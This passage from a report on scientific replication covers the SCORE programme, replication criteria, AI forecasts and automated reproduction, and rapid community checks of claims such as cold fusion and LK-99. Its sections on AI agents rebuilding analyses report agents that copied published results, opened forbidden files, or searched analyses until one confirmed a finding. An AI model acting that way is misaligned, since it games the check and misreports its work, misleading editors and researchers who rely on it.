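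An explanation of a theorem can similarly be tested on a new problem. A student who has understood the tiles can work out what happens with cubes, while one who has memorised the explanation probably can't. Explanations of the Riemann hypothesis can be tested more sharply. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares the zeta function's main symmetry but has zeros off the critical line. Any explanation of the hypothesis has to identify a property that the zeta function has and this function lacks. An explanation that relies only on the shared symmetry must be wrong or incomplete, however clearly an AI system has written it.

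## Replication and its automation

A mathematician can test an explanation of a theorem by trying it on a new problem, but researchers testing an experimental finding usually have to collect new data, which takes time and participants, cells or samples. AI systems can already redo many data analyses in minutes, but how much they can help with replication depends on where the new data come from.

### The SCORE programme

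Some of the best evidence on how often published findings hold up comes from SCORE, the social and behavioural science programme introduced earlier. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded the programme, which began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. SCORE's researchers drew on claims from 3,900 papers, published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and tested different samples of them for reproducibility, robustness and replicability.

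The reproducibility teams often couldn't start, because data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers they assessed. According to the Center for Open Science, they approximately reproduced 74% of the 143 papers they tested and precisely reproduced 54%. For papers with shared data and code, the figures were 91% and 77%, but they fell to 38% and 11% when a team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census records. Many of the failures therefore probably reflect missing materials rather than false findings.

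To test robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% gave one within 0.2. More of them, 74%, supported the original conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

The replications had the worst results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 164 papers that researchers tested with new data. The new studies found a statistically significant effect with the original pattern for 49% of the papers, no significant effect for about 40%, and a significant effect with an opposing pattern for about 10%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the share of the variation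 that the effect accounts for (the square of the correlation) fell from about 6% to 1%.

The effects were smaller partly because journals mostly publish significant results. In a small study, an effect often reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated it, so a new study will tend to find a smaller one. The replication teams used larger samples, with a median of 545 compared with 206 in the original studies. Their median power was 99.6%, so a typical replication would almost certainly have detected an effect of the size first reported. But if the true correlation is only 0.10, a simple study of 545 people has about a 65% chance of detecting it. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that are much smaller than the original estimates.

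SCORE also found that different measures of credibility were only weakly related. Even if anyone can reproduce a paper's numbers, its findings may not replicate with new participants, so automating the easier tests would tell us little about which findings replicate.

### Why the success rate depends on the criterion

The 49% figure is based on the most common criterion for a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues compared this criterion with 12 others, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The trials of the sleeping drug show how criteria can disagree. The original trial found a benefit of 20 minutes, with an interval from 3 to 37. The larger trial found 6 minutes, with an interval from −3 to 15.

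| Criterion | Sleeping drug | SCORE papers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | Passes: 9 minutes, with an interval from about 1 to 17 | 75% |
| The new estimate is within the range expected from the uncertainty of both studies | Passes: 6 is between 1 and 39 | 51% |
| The new study finds a significant effect with the same pattern | Fails: the interval includes zero | 49% |
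| The new estimate is inside the original interval | Passes: 6 is between 3 and 37 | 39% |
| The original estimate is inside the new interval | Fails: 20 is above 15 | 29% |

Combining the studies gives the highest success rate because it counts the original evidence again, and SCORE selected only claims with positive results. If publication favours inflated estimates, the combined estimate will be inflated too. A replication can fail the two criteria at the bottom of the table by finding an effect much larger than the original.

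The best criterion depends on what people want to know. A pharmacologist asking whether the drug does anything might combine the trials. A patient deciding whether to put up with side effects needs to know how much extra sleep to expect, and 6 minutes is very different from 20. A claim that "half of social science fails to replicate" is incomplete without the criterion. Developers who train AI to predict replication also have to choose a criterion, because it determines which findings the system learns to classify as failures.

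### Human and machine forecasts

If forecasters could tell which findings will replicate, scientists could spend their time on the doubtful or important ones. SCORE tested two ways of collecting human forecasts. In Replication Markets, people traded assets linked to replication outcomes, and the organisers read the prices as probabilities. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim, and then the organisers combined the participants' estimates.

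*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares these forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%, while the best version of each reached 76% and 78%, respectively. These results are useful, but 37 is a small number of tests. If the markets got 27 right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%.

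SCORE's machine forecasts did much worse. Developers built three AI systems to predict the experts' judgements, one of them a market in which bots traded. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, the forecasts modestly resembled the spread of human judgements but did not distinguish the findings that replicated from those that did not.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition for newer systems. Entries were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If a system gives a finding an 80% chance of replicating, it scores 0.04 when the finding replicates and 0.64 when it doesn't. A system with no information about the claims can score 0.25 by always answering 50%.

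In the first round, none of the ten teams did better than 0.25 on 132 claims. In the second, all 15 teams did better than 0.25 on 130 claims. Of the fifth of claims that the systems rated most likely to replicate, 78% replicated, compared with 33% of the fifth rated least likely. The final round used 41 claims about health behaviour, from a project outside SCORE. The Center for Open Science reports that only eight of 15 teams did better than 0.25 in this round, though the systems still separated the claims fairly well, with 61% of the highest-rated claims replicating compared with 29% of the lowest-rated.

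These results count only each team's best model, so they probably overstate how well a user who had to choose a model in advance would do. The last round may be the most realistic because the subject was new. The systems were overconfident about the claims they rated highest, perhaps because they had learned from earlier rounds in which more findings replicated. The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 for practical use.

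The newer systems therefore do better than SCORE's machine forecasts, which failed completely, but these figures don't show whether they match people, because people and systems forecast different claims. Even a good forecast cannot replace a replication. A system that has learned what unreliable papers looked like in the past may misjudge a new kind of study, and if journals used its scores, authors could learn to write papers that it rates highly.

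### What replication costs

SCORE took about seven years, although teams started replications of only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, or 11% of the total. Each team wrote a plan before collecting data, and independent reviewers examined it, along with an original author if one was willing. The organisers had chosen the eligible papers at random, but each replication needed a team with the right expertise, equipment, money and time. Teams were less likely to take on studies that were expensive to repeat, and nobody knows whether those findings are more or less reliable than the rest.

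Laboratory work can be even harder to replicate. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which Timothy Errington and colleagues completed in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. After eight years and about $2 million, the team had repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for the team to design a replication without asking the original authors, and for about a third of the experiments, those authors did not reply or gave no useful help. Once work began, about two thirds of the plans needed changes, for example because cells did not behave as expected. For effects that were originally positive, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the original experiments.

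AI could plausibly remove some of these obstacles. A system that reads a manuscript before publication could list the missing doses, temperatures or cell types while the authors still remember them. It could also help write the replication plan. But it couldn't make cells grow faster, and an author who refuses to send materials to a colleague may also refuse a request written by AI.

### Rerunning published code

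Reproducing an analysis avoids most of these costs because the data already exist. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built a system that tries to reproduce political science papers without human help:

1. The system reads the published paper, finds the link to its data and code, and downloads them.
2. It prepares the code to run on a new computer, for instance by correcting file locations, then runs everything and records every regression, the standard method for estimating relationships between variables.
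3. It extracts the coefficients, which are the estimated effects, from the paper's regression tables. It rounds the newly calculated ones to the same number of decimal places and looks for exact matches.
4. If too few match, it makes up to three attempts to fix the problem before giving a verdict.

Claude directs the work and decides what to try when something fails, but ordinary programs do all the calculations. This matters because a language model could invent a coefficient, whereas a fixed program given the same inputs returns the same number every time.

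One of the papers studied vote buying in Colombia. The system ran 25 scripts and matched 31 of the paper's 35 coefficients. The other four depended on a survey that the authors could not legally share. The process, including further statistical tests, took less than four minutes.

Xu and Yang sampled 384 papers published between 2010 and 2025 in three leading journals. Of these, 109 had no posted data or code, and another 24 could not be reproduced because their data were restricted. The system fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251, or 94.4%. That is 62% of the original sample, so unavailable materials caused far more failures than faulty code. Papers that entered full execution took a median of less than ten minutes, and the most complex took about an hour.

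The 94.4% also depends heavily on earlier human work. All three journals introduced data-sharing rules in the 2010s and, at different times, began checking authors' code before publication. After adjusting for how they sampled papers, Xu and Yang estimate that full reproducibility rose from 29.6% before the main reforms to 79.8% afterwards. Unchecked code is much less reliable. The World Bank, which checks its own researchers' work, finds that only one in five submissions reproduces on first review, and the average submission needs more than two rounds of revision. Automated checks might therefore help most before publication, when authors can still supply a missing file.

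The system checks only coefficients in regression tables. It ignores figures and does not require standard errors, which measure uncertainty, to match. In the sleeping drug trial, it would accept an average benefit of 20 minutes even if the reported interval was far too narrow. A coefficient of 0.03 might also match one from the wrong regression by coincidence, but this is unlikely to happen for every coefficient in a paper.

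### Rebuilding the analysis from the text

Rerunning the authors' code repeats whatever they did, including anything they forgot to mention. A more demanding test is to write new code from the paper's description of its methods. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents this task for 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced.

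A language model first described each paper's methods without the results and removed the numbers from copies of its tables. The agents received only the description, the blank tables and the original data, and wrote code to fill in the tables. In early trials, agents that could see the results had often copied them, so the researchers looked for signs that an agent had opened forbidden files or typed in numbers it had not calculated.

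The three agents that did best on this measure got the direction of an effect right 85% to 91% of the time. The most accurate agent used GPT-5.4, and more than 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones. That standard is fairly lenient, since an agent could report a benefit of 4 minutes instead of 20 for the sleeping drug and still pass.

Most discrepancies came from papers that had not fully described their methods, and fewer from mistakes by the agents. Kohler and colleagues relied partly on an AI system to identify these causes, so the split is uncertain. But a failed attempt can be useful to an author even if the agent is to blame, because the author can see which instructions the agent misread, and a human reader might misread them too.

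*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Kasirzadeh et al., 2026) tested agents on a larger set of tasks, SocSci-Repro-Bench, and did give them the original code. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did substantially better. Giving the agents the published paper helped slightly but biased their answers when the materials could not reproduce the result. An agent that knows the expected number may report it without reproducing it, as happened in the early trials by Kohler and colleagues.

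Subtle changes to the prompt could also lead agents to try different analyses until one confirmed the published finding. An editor who asks an agent to "confirm" a result may therefore get a less reliable check than one who asks what the data show. Hiding the original results until the agent has finished would reduce both problems.

### Teams with and without AI

An experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 tested whether AI helps people check published research. The working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, describes how 288 researchers were randomly divided into 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use it as an assistant, and others let an AI system do the checking with minimal guidance.

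In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that teams with an AI assistant did no better than teams without one. Both did much better than the AI-led teams, which reproduced 37% of the results. They conclude that general-purpose models offered no immediate advantage when people were supervising the work, but that AI could still be valuable for papers nobody would otherwise check. That seems right when the AI reproduces a result, since a matching number is easy to confirm. A failure is harder to use because someone has to find out whether the paper or the AI was at fault.

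The teams used ChatGPT in 2024, when its main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Later agents are clearly better at rerunning code. Xu and Yang's system reproduced 94.4% of usable papers on its own, although it was tested on different papers and built for this one task. It is less clear whether current agents would help a skilled team find errors or judge an analysis. Only another randomised comparison could settle that, and it should measure the time each team takes, since an assistant that finds the same errors in a tenth of the time would still be valuable.

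### Errors that rerunning repeats

The audit of 110 economics and political science articles mentioned earlier, in which independent teams found substantive coding errors in 26 even though 85% were reproducible, shows how little a successful rerun can guarantee. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) gives examples:

- Some datasets contained large numbers of duplicated observations.
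- Some code mislabelled who had received the treatment, in at least one case for every observation.
- Some articles reported one statistical model while the code used another.

Suppose a programmer in the sleeping drug trial accidentally swapped the labels for the drug and the placebo. The code would show that the drug reduced sleep by 20 minutes, and every rerun would produce the same result. Researchers might notice the mistake because the result is surprising. If the drug actually reduced sleep, the same mistake would make it look effective, and they would be less likely to look for an error.

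Rebuilding an analysis from the text could reveal that the original code used the wrong statistical model, since the new code would follow the article. It might not reveal duplicated observations if the agent started from the same faulty dataset. Only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code used to clean it, so the human teams probably missed some errors too.

The teams spent an average of 13 active days on each article, while an automated rerun takes minutes. They spent much of that time testing other reasonable analyses, and 72% of the significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. Teams with more coding experience found lower robustness, which suggests that skill still matters in choosing what to test. If AI takes over the rerunning, people will have more time to test other analyses.

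### New data without new experiments

A replication can use existing data instead of a new experiment. SCORE tested 66 of its 164 replicated papers with existing data that the original authors had not used, such as another survey. Their success rate was 51%, close to the 48% for papers that needed newly collected data. AI can probably speed up this kind of replication most, because an agent can search archives, match the variables and run the analysis. Kohler and colleagues mention a benchmark, ReplicatorBench, that tests agents on finding new data for the same hypothesis.

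The method works only if the right data already exist. It suits a claim about income and voting, which many surveys cover, much better than a claim about how people react to a particular photograph. The new data must also be independent of the original data. If an agent picks a later release of the original survey that includes many of the same respondents, the two results will partly agree because they share data.

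### Automated laboratories

There is direct evidence that robots can test published claims by making new measurements. In 2022 Katherine Roper, Ross King and colleagues used software to extract claims from 12,260 papers about how drugs change gene activity in breast cancer, and selected 74 to test. Two teams used Eve, a robotic laboratory, to test them on two types of breast cancer cell. They found statistically significant evidence that 43 of the results were repeatable under the same conditions, and that 22 held under different ones.

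The claims that failed the broader test may still be true, since a drug may affect one type of cell and not another. The claims were also simple, of the form "this drug raises the activity of this gene", which suits a robot that moves liquids between small containers. Eve could not have repeated the many experiments in the cancer biology project that involved mice. People also chose the claims and helped run the tests, so the study showed that automation can increase the number of replications without removing the need for scientists.

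Robots may also make methods easier to share. If one laboratory can send another the exact program its robot followed, the second has fewer details to guess than the cancer biology teams did. But the same program will repeat any systematic mistake. A second laboratory using A-Lab's robots and software would probably have made the same powders and misidentified the same ones. An independent replication needs at least a different way of interpreting the measurements, and preferably different equipment and suppliers.

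### Simulated participants

In psychology, researchers can ask a language model to answer as if it were thousands of different people, which takes minutes and costs very little. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects in 70 American survey experiments. The correlation was just as high for experiments that had not been published when the model was trained, so it had not simply memorised the results.

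In 2025, Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou ran a test closer to replication, giving three models 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, well above the success rate in SCORE. But when the original study had found no effect, the models still produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time.

Judging by these figures, a significant result from simulated participants is almost no evidence that an effect exists. Suppose a simulation finds an effect in 77 of 100 cases where people show one, and in 75 of 100 where they don't. A researcher who gave an effect a 50% chance of being real should raise that only to 77 ÷ (77 + 75), or about 51%. The comparison is rough, since some of the original findings were probably wrong and newer models may do better. But part of the problem is sample size. A researcher can create 100,000 simulated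 people at almost no cost, and with that many, even a tiny bias in the model becomes statistically significant.

A simulation is also not a replication by this field's definition, because it collects no new data from people. It is better understood as a forecast, and Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest it can be a good one. Researchers could use it to choose between ten versions of a questionnaire, then give the best version to real participants. They would save the money needed to test the other nine, but the final study would still need as many people as before.

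## How communities tested surprising claims, from cold fusion to LK-99

Replication teams usually test one paper at a time, years after it appeared. But when a public claim would overturn a law of physics or transform the world's energy supply, dozens of groups may drop their own work and test it within days. This rapid community verification happens outside formal peer review, with no editor to assign the work or announce a verdict. The groups report their results in preprints, talks, emails and social media posts.

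### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, so that deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode. According to *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, a June 1989 article in *Physics Today*, they claimed that the fusing deuterium gave off four times as much heat as the power they put in.

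Lewenstein, in *Cold fusion saga*, notes that any high-school laboratory would have had the equipment to attempt the cold fusion experiment. Instructions were harder to get, and many scientists first worked from news reports and faxed copies of an unpublished paper. Lewenstein (1995), in *From Fax to Facts*, uses the episode to show that scientists communicate through many media.

Physicists could test the cold fusion claim by calculating how many neutrons fusion should release for a given amount of heat. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, about half the time they produce a neutron and release 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV), and otherwise they produce a proton and release 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt of heat would therefore require about 1.7 trillion fusions a second and release more than 800 billion neutrons a second, enough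 to kill a person standing beside the cell within an hour. Fleischmann and Pons reported only tens of thousands of neutrons a second, and suggested that an unknown nuclear process produced most of the heat.

The first tests of cold fusion gave confusing results. On 10 April researchers at Texas A&M University reported excess heat and a team at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, but the Georgia Tech team withdrew its result within days because its detector had been responding to heat. Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989) recounts that two postdocs at Caltech began testing the claim for fun, and that the project ended up taking over a nuclear astrophysics facility for months. Nathan Lewis and Steven Koonin presented Caltech's case against cold fusion to the American Physical Society on 1 May. The physicist David Goodstein, writing in Engineering & Science (1994), thought this meeting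 had effectively ended the five-week-old controversy.

Other laboratories kept testing for months. Harwell, a British government laboratory, stopped in June after spending about half a million dollars and finding nothing. The US Energy Department's laboratories spent about $1 million a month for three or four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. The department's Energy Research Advisory Board published its final report, *Cold Fusion Research*, in November 1989. The advisers had visited six laboratories and studied at least 114 papers and other communications, according to ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021).

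Measuring heat reliably was much harder than building a cell. Suppose a cell runs at 5 volts and uses 1 watt. About 0.31 watts go into splitting heavy water into gases. If the gases escape, the other 0.69 watts become heat. If they recombine inside the cell, the whole watt becomes heat, and a researcher who assumed the gases had escaped would report a 45% gain without any fusion. This mistake can't explain a fourfold gain, and nobody found a single error that accounted for every positive report, which is probably one reason a small group of researchers still works on cold fusion. The Energy Department reviewed the field again in 2004 and reached similar conclusions.

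### Faster-than-light neutrinos

The OPERA experiment, in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, sent from CERN, about 730 kilometres away near Geneva. After months of looking for a mistake, the OPERA team reported on 23 September 2011 that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would. The team published a detailed account of its method and asked other physicists for help.

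Physicists first checked OPERA's claim of faster-than-light neutrinos with calculations. In 1987, neutrinos and light from an exploding star had reached Earth within hours of each other after travelling for about 168,000 years. OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light by one part in 40,000, and at that speed the star's neutrinos would have arrived about four years before its light. This comparison was not conclusive because the star's neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's. Six days after the announcement, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow raised the stronger objection that neutrinos moving faster than light would lose much of their energy on the way. OPERA had seen no such loss.

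In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed any doubt about when each neutrino had set out. The neutrinos still seemed early, because the team was using the same clocks. In February 2012 it found a loose fibre-optic cable that had delayed the timing signal to the detector's clock by about 73 nanoseconds. The clock therefore ran behind and recorded each arrival too early. A second, smaller fault partly offset this error. On 16 March ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, reported that neutrinos from the same beam travelled at the speed of light.

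### Ranga Dias's superconductors

A superconductor carries current without resistance and expels magnetic fields. All well-established superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure. In October 2020, Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen became a superconductor at about 15 °C under roughly 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure.

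Few laboratories can reach such pressures, and the team had not determined the compound's exact structure, so the easiest test was to examine the data. The physicist Jorge Hirsch soon asked for the raw magnetic measurements, but Dias's team did not release them until late 2021, more than 400 days after publication. Within weeks, Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel were arguing that the supposedly raw numbers looked derived from the published curve. *Nature* retracted the paper against the authors' wishes in September 2022, 712 days after publication, because the team had processed the data in a non-standard way that the paper did not describe.

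In March 2023 Dias and a larger team reported in *Nature* that a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen was a superconductor at 21 °C and about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure. Many more laboratories could test this claim, and a group at Nanjing University posted a negative result about a week later. But Dias could reply that other groups had made a different material. In September eight of the 11 authors asked *Nature* to retract the paper, saying that it misrepresented the materials, the measurements and the data processing. *Nature* retracted it in November. The University of Rochester later found that Dias had committed research misconduct.

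### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, researchers at a small company in Seoul posted two preprints about LK-99, a material made of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed it was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. They reported a sharp drop in its resistance near 105 °C, and a video showed a piece of it partly levitating over a magnet.

The preprints included a recipe that required common chemicals and three or four days of heating. Professional and amateur scientists around the world tried it (Institute of Physics, CAS, 2023), and some posted their progress online. Groups in India and China reported the first failures on 31 July. The same day, a theorist's preprint raised hopes by suggesting that LK-99's electrons might behave like those in some superconductors. Over the next few days, other groups posted videos of levitating flakes.

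An important clue was that the recipe for LK-99 also produces copper sulfide, Cu₂S. The recipe combines lanarkite, Pb₂(SO₄)O, with copper phosphide, Cu₃P. Making one unit of LK-99, Pb₉Cu(PO₄)₆O, takes five units of lanarkite and six of copper phosphide, which together contain 18 copper atoms and five sulfur atoms. LK-99 uses one of the copper atoms and none of the sulfur, and some of the remaining 17 copper atoms and five sulfur atoms combine into copper sulfide.

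Chemists already knew that copper sulfide changes its crystal structure at about 104 °C, almost exactly where LK-99's resistance dropped. In August a team at the Institute of Physics in Beijing measured pure copper sulfide and LK-99 that contained it. The resistivity of copper sulfide fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 near that temperature, according to *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023). On a graph that includes the much higher values before the drop, the values after it can look like zero. Ordinary magnetism could also explain the partial levitation, because it can make a flake tilt upwards with one edge still touching the magnet.

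By 16 August, when the journalist Dan Garisto summarised the evidence for *Nature*, most specialists considered the question settled. Later tests strengthened the case. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) reports reproducing the strange signals by following the published recipe. It found the same signals in pure copper sulfide, but none in a sample of LK-99 without copper sulfide. That sample was an insulator, with more than 10¹⁶ times the resistivity of copper metal.

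### What made verification fast

The table gives the number of days from the announcement or publication. The consensus dates are approximate. For Dias's claims, they are the retraction dates, although many specialists had rejected the claims earlier.

| Claim | Days to first serious doubt | Days to rough consensus | Cost of an attempt | Openness of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion | A few | 39 | Low for a cell, high for reliable measurements | Few details at first |
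| OPERA | 6 | 175 | An accelerator and an underground detector | Detailed account and a request for help |
| Dias, 2020 | Probably a few weeks | 712 | Specialised high-pressure equipment | Raw data withheld for over a year |
| Dias, 2023 | About 7 | 244 | Moderate | Disputes over the material and data |
| LK-99 | 9 | 25 | A furnace and a few days | Public but imprecise recipe |

The first doubts came quickly in every case, usually because an outsider did a calculation or a cheap test. The time to consensus varied much more, and was shortest for LK-99, which many groups could make cheaply from a public recipe. OPERA's team was at least as open, but outsiders could not inspect the faulty cable. For Dias's first claim, withheld data delayed even critics who could check the claim without a laboratory.

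Fast verification also depends on whether a failed attempt is informative. A chemist who makes LK-99 and sees no superconductivity may have used the wrong recipe, and *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* attributes the varied early results to the lack of a precise recipe. Explaining the original signal avoids this problem. Once researchers had shown that copper sulfide caused the drop in resistance, nobody needed to keep trying to make a better sample.

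Early confirmations are weaker evidence than they seem. If 40 groups test a false claim and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly seeing the effect, the chance that at least one reports a success is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Excited groups are also likely to announce a success sooner than a failure, so the first reports can be positive even when most groups have found nothing.

### Masullo's draft

A written proof should suit this kind of testing, because anyone who can follow it has everything they need to check it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page, human-written draft mentioned earlier, in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the draft was "so far looking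 good" and asked readers to check it quickly. He had hoped to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish it first.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. At two pages an hour, one person would have needed about 12 working weeks to read the draft carefully. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news agency, lists the problems collected by the mathematician John Baez. One important calculation might be wrong, one inference did not follow, and the part meant to reach the final conclusion was only a placeholder.

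Some of these objections are easier to confirm than others. Anyone can see that a section is missing, but it takes a specialist to decide whether a doubtful calculation ruins the argument. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) gave little weight to AI reports of "serious" errors in the draft because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to mistakes that are easy to fix. Persiflage was sceptical of the proof for other reasons, and thought that Vakil should not have posted it because readers would take the posting as an endorsement.

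The first serious doubts took eight hours to appear, and the argument was still unsettled several days later, when Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, said that a major revision was under way. The draft was also easy to fault. Masullo said he had known that it contained many errors and was not ready to circulate. By the next day, the Lean proof had established that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so readers were testing only whether Masullo's argument worked.

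### Hundreds of surprising claims a month

LK-99 attracted dozens of replication efforts, according to the University of Illinois (2023), partly because room-temperature superconductors are so rarely announced. If 300 surprising claims appeared every month and 300 groups were each willing to test one, the more interesting claims would attract more groups. If the second most interesting claim attracted half as many groups as the first, the third a third as many, and so on, the first would get about 48 tests and the tenth about five. More than 250 claims would average less than one test each.

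One test is often not enough. If an effect is real but hard to produce, so that a competent group has only a 30% chance of seeing it, five groups will all fail about 17% of the time and ten about 3%. In the example, only the top four claims would get ten or more tests. The community would test a few famous claims thoroughly and leave most others to be tested by whoever happened to need them.

Mathematicians have already complained about this burden. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) protested against a Caltech event where participants would use $2 million in AI credits to attack open problems. The letter objects that AI companies get the prestige while mathematicians verify, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay. It doesn't count the hours this takes, but the complaint is plausible given OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Experts still work through some AI proofs in detail.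 Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes one such proof, of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, but notes that experts had not worked through other recent AI proofs in this way.

AI testers could supply much of the missing attention when everything needed for the test is in a file. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports checking all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's release without understanding any of them. One volunteer with a computer can therefore give hundreds of obscure theorems a check that only a famous theorem would once have received, though it is narrower than a mathematician's check.

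For experimental claims, AI could mostly help by raising the first doubts sooner. A current model could probably work out within minutes of the cold fusion announcement that fusion should have produced far more neutrons than were detected. Given the LK-99 recipe, it might also notice the leftover copper and sulfur and search the literature for a copper compound that changes phase near 105 °C. The right explanation is easier to pick out in hindsight, and the model would probably also suggest several wrong ones that someone would have to test. Robots like A-Lab's could do some of that testing for a material like LK-99, but they couldn't help with a loose cable in a neutrino experiment in Italy or with data that a team refuses to release.

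AI testers could also create a new backlog of objections. If they raise ten objections to each of 300 claims a month, authors and specialists have 3,000 to consider. Testers could reduce the load by submitting only objections that others can confirm quickly, such as a failed calculation, a missing section or a program that reproduces an error.

### Why famous cases may mislead

People remember cold fusion and LK-99 because many scientists cared about them and reached a clear answer. The table would not include a false claim that nobody tested or a true one that specialists dismissed too soon. This survivorship bias makes rapid community verification look more dependable than it may be. All the claims in the table also failed, so it offers no evidence about how well communities recognise surprising results that are true.

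Scientific communities can recognise some true surprising claims quickly. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported signs of superconductivity in a copper oxide at a much higher temperature than physicists expected. A group in Tokyo confirmed it by the end of the year, and by March 1987 many laboratories were making related materials. But communities can be slow to accept a true result. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats. He did not publish until 1984, and the chemist Linus Pauling rejected the idea for the rest of his life.

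Adding more famous cases would not remove the bias, because fame makes the sample unrepresentative. Researchers could instead draw 100 claims at random from a month's announcements and follow them for two years, recording which ones anyone tested, how long that took and whether the community's first impression was right. They would also have to pay for tests of the claims that everyone else had ignored.

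## COVID-19 as a test of fast science

In 2020, researchers produced tens of thousands of papers on COVID-19 within months, and doctors and governments had to act on results that few people had checked. Researchers wrote nearly all of these papers without AI, but the pandemic is the best test so far of how science copes when output rises much faster than the capacity to review it.

### More papers and faster review

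Fraser, Brierley and colleagues counted more than 125,000 papers about COVID-19 in the first ten months of 2020, including 30,260 preprints (*The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, 2021). Researchers posted 10,232 of these preprints on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and its medical counterpart, medRxiv. During the Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016, they had posted 78 preprints about that virus on bioRxiv.

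Journals sped up too, though estimates of how much vary with the sample. Helliwell, Bolton and colleagues (2020), in *Global academic response to COVID‐19*, found that journals accepted early COVID-19 papers a median of five days after submission, compared with 71.5 days for papers on MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease. Some of the COVID-19 papers were presumably short reports or commentaries, which are quick to review. An analysis cited in *Monitoring Information Flow on Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* found a smaller change across 14 journals, from an average of 117 days to 60. Fraser and colleagues found a median of 68 days from preprint to journal publication for COVID-19 papers, compared with 116 days for papers on other subjects.

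Preprints on other subjects took about as long to reach a journal as they had in 2019, so the faster reviews of COVID-19 papers don't seem to have delayed them. Referees may have answered sooner and worked longer hours, or they may have read less carefully. At least one rushed decision was a mistake. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* describes a paper, on how the virus infects immune cells, that a journal accepted three days after submission and later retracted.

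### What review changed

If referees were correcting many mistakes, the published papers should differ from the preprints. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the published versions. A main conclusion had clearly changed in about 15 of the COVID-19 papers (17.2%) and seven of the others (7.2%). With numbers this small, chance may account for some of the difference. The new conclusion contradicted the old one in only one of the 184.

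Reports of clinical trials changed even less in substance between preprint and publication. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 preprints from 2021, of which journals published 119. At least one outcome, analysis, result or conclusion differed from the preprint in 55% of the published papers, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

These comparisons are only partly reassuring. A conclusion can survive review because it is sound or because the referees couldn't see its flaws. Both studies also leave out preprints that no journal published, which probably include many of the worst.

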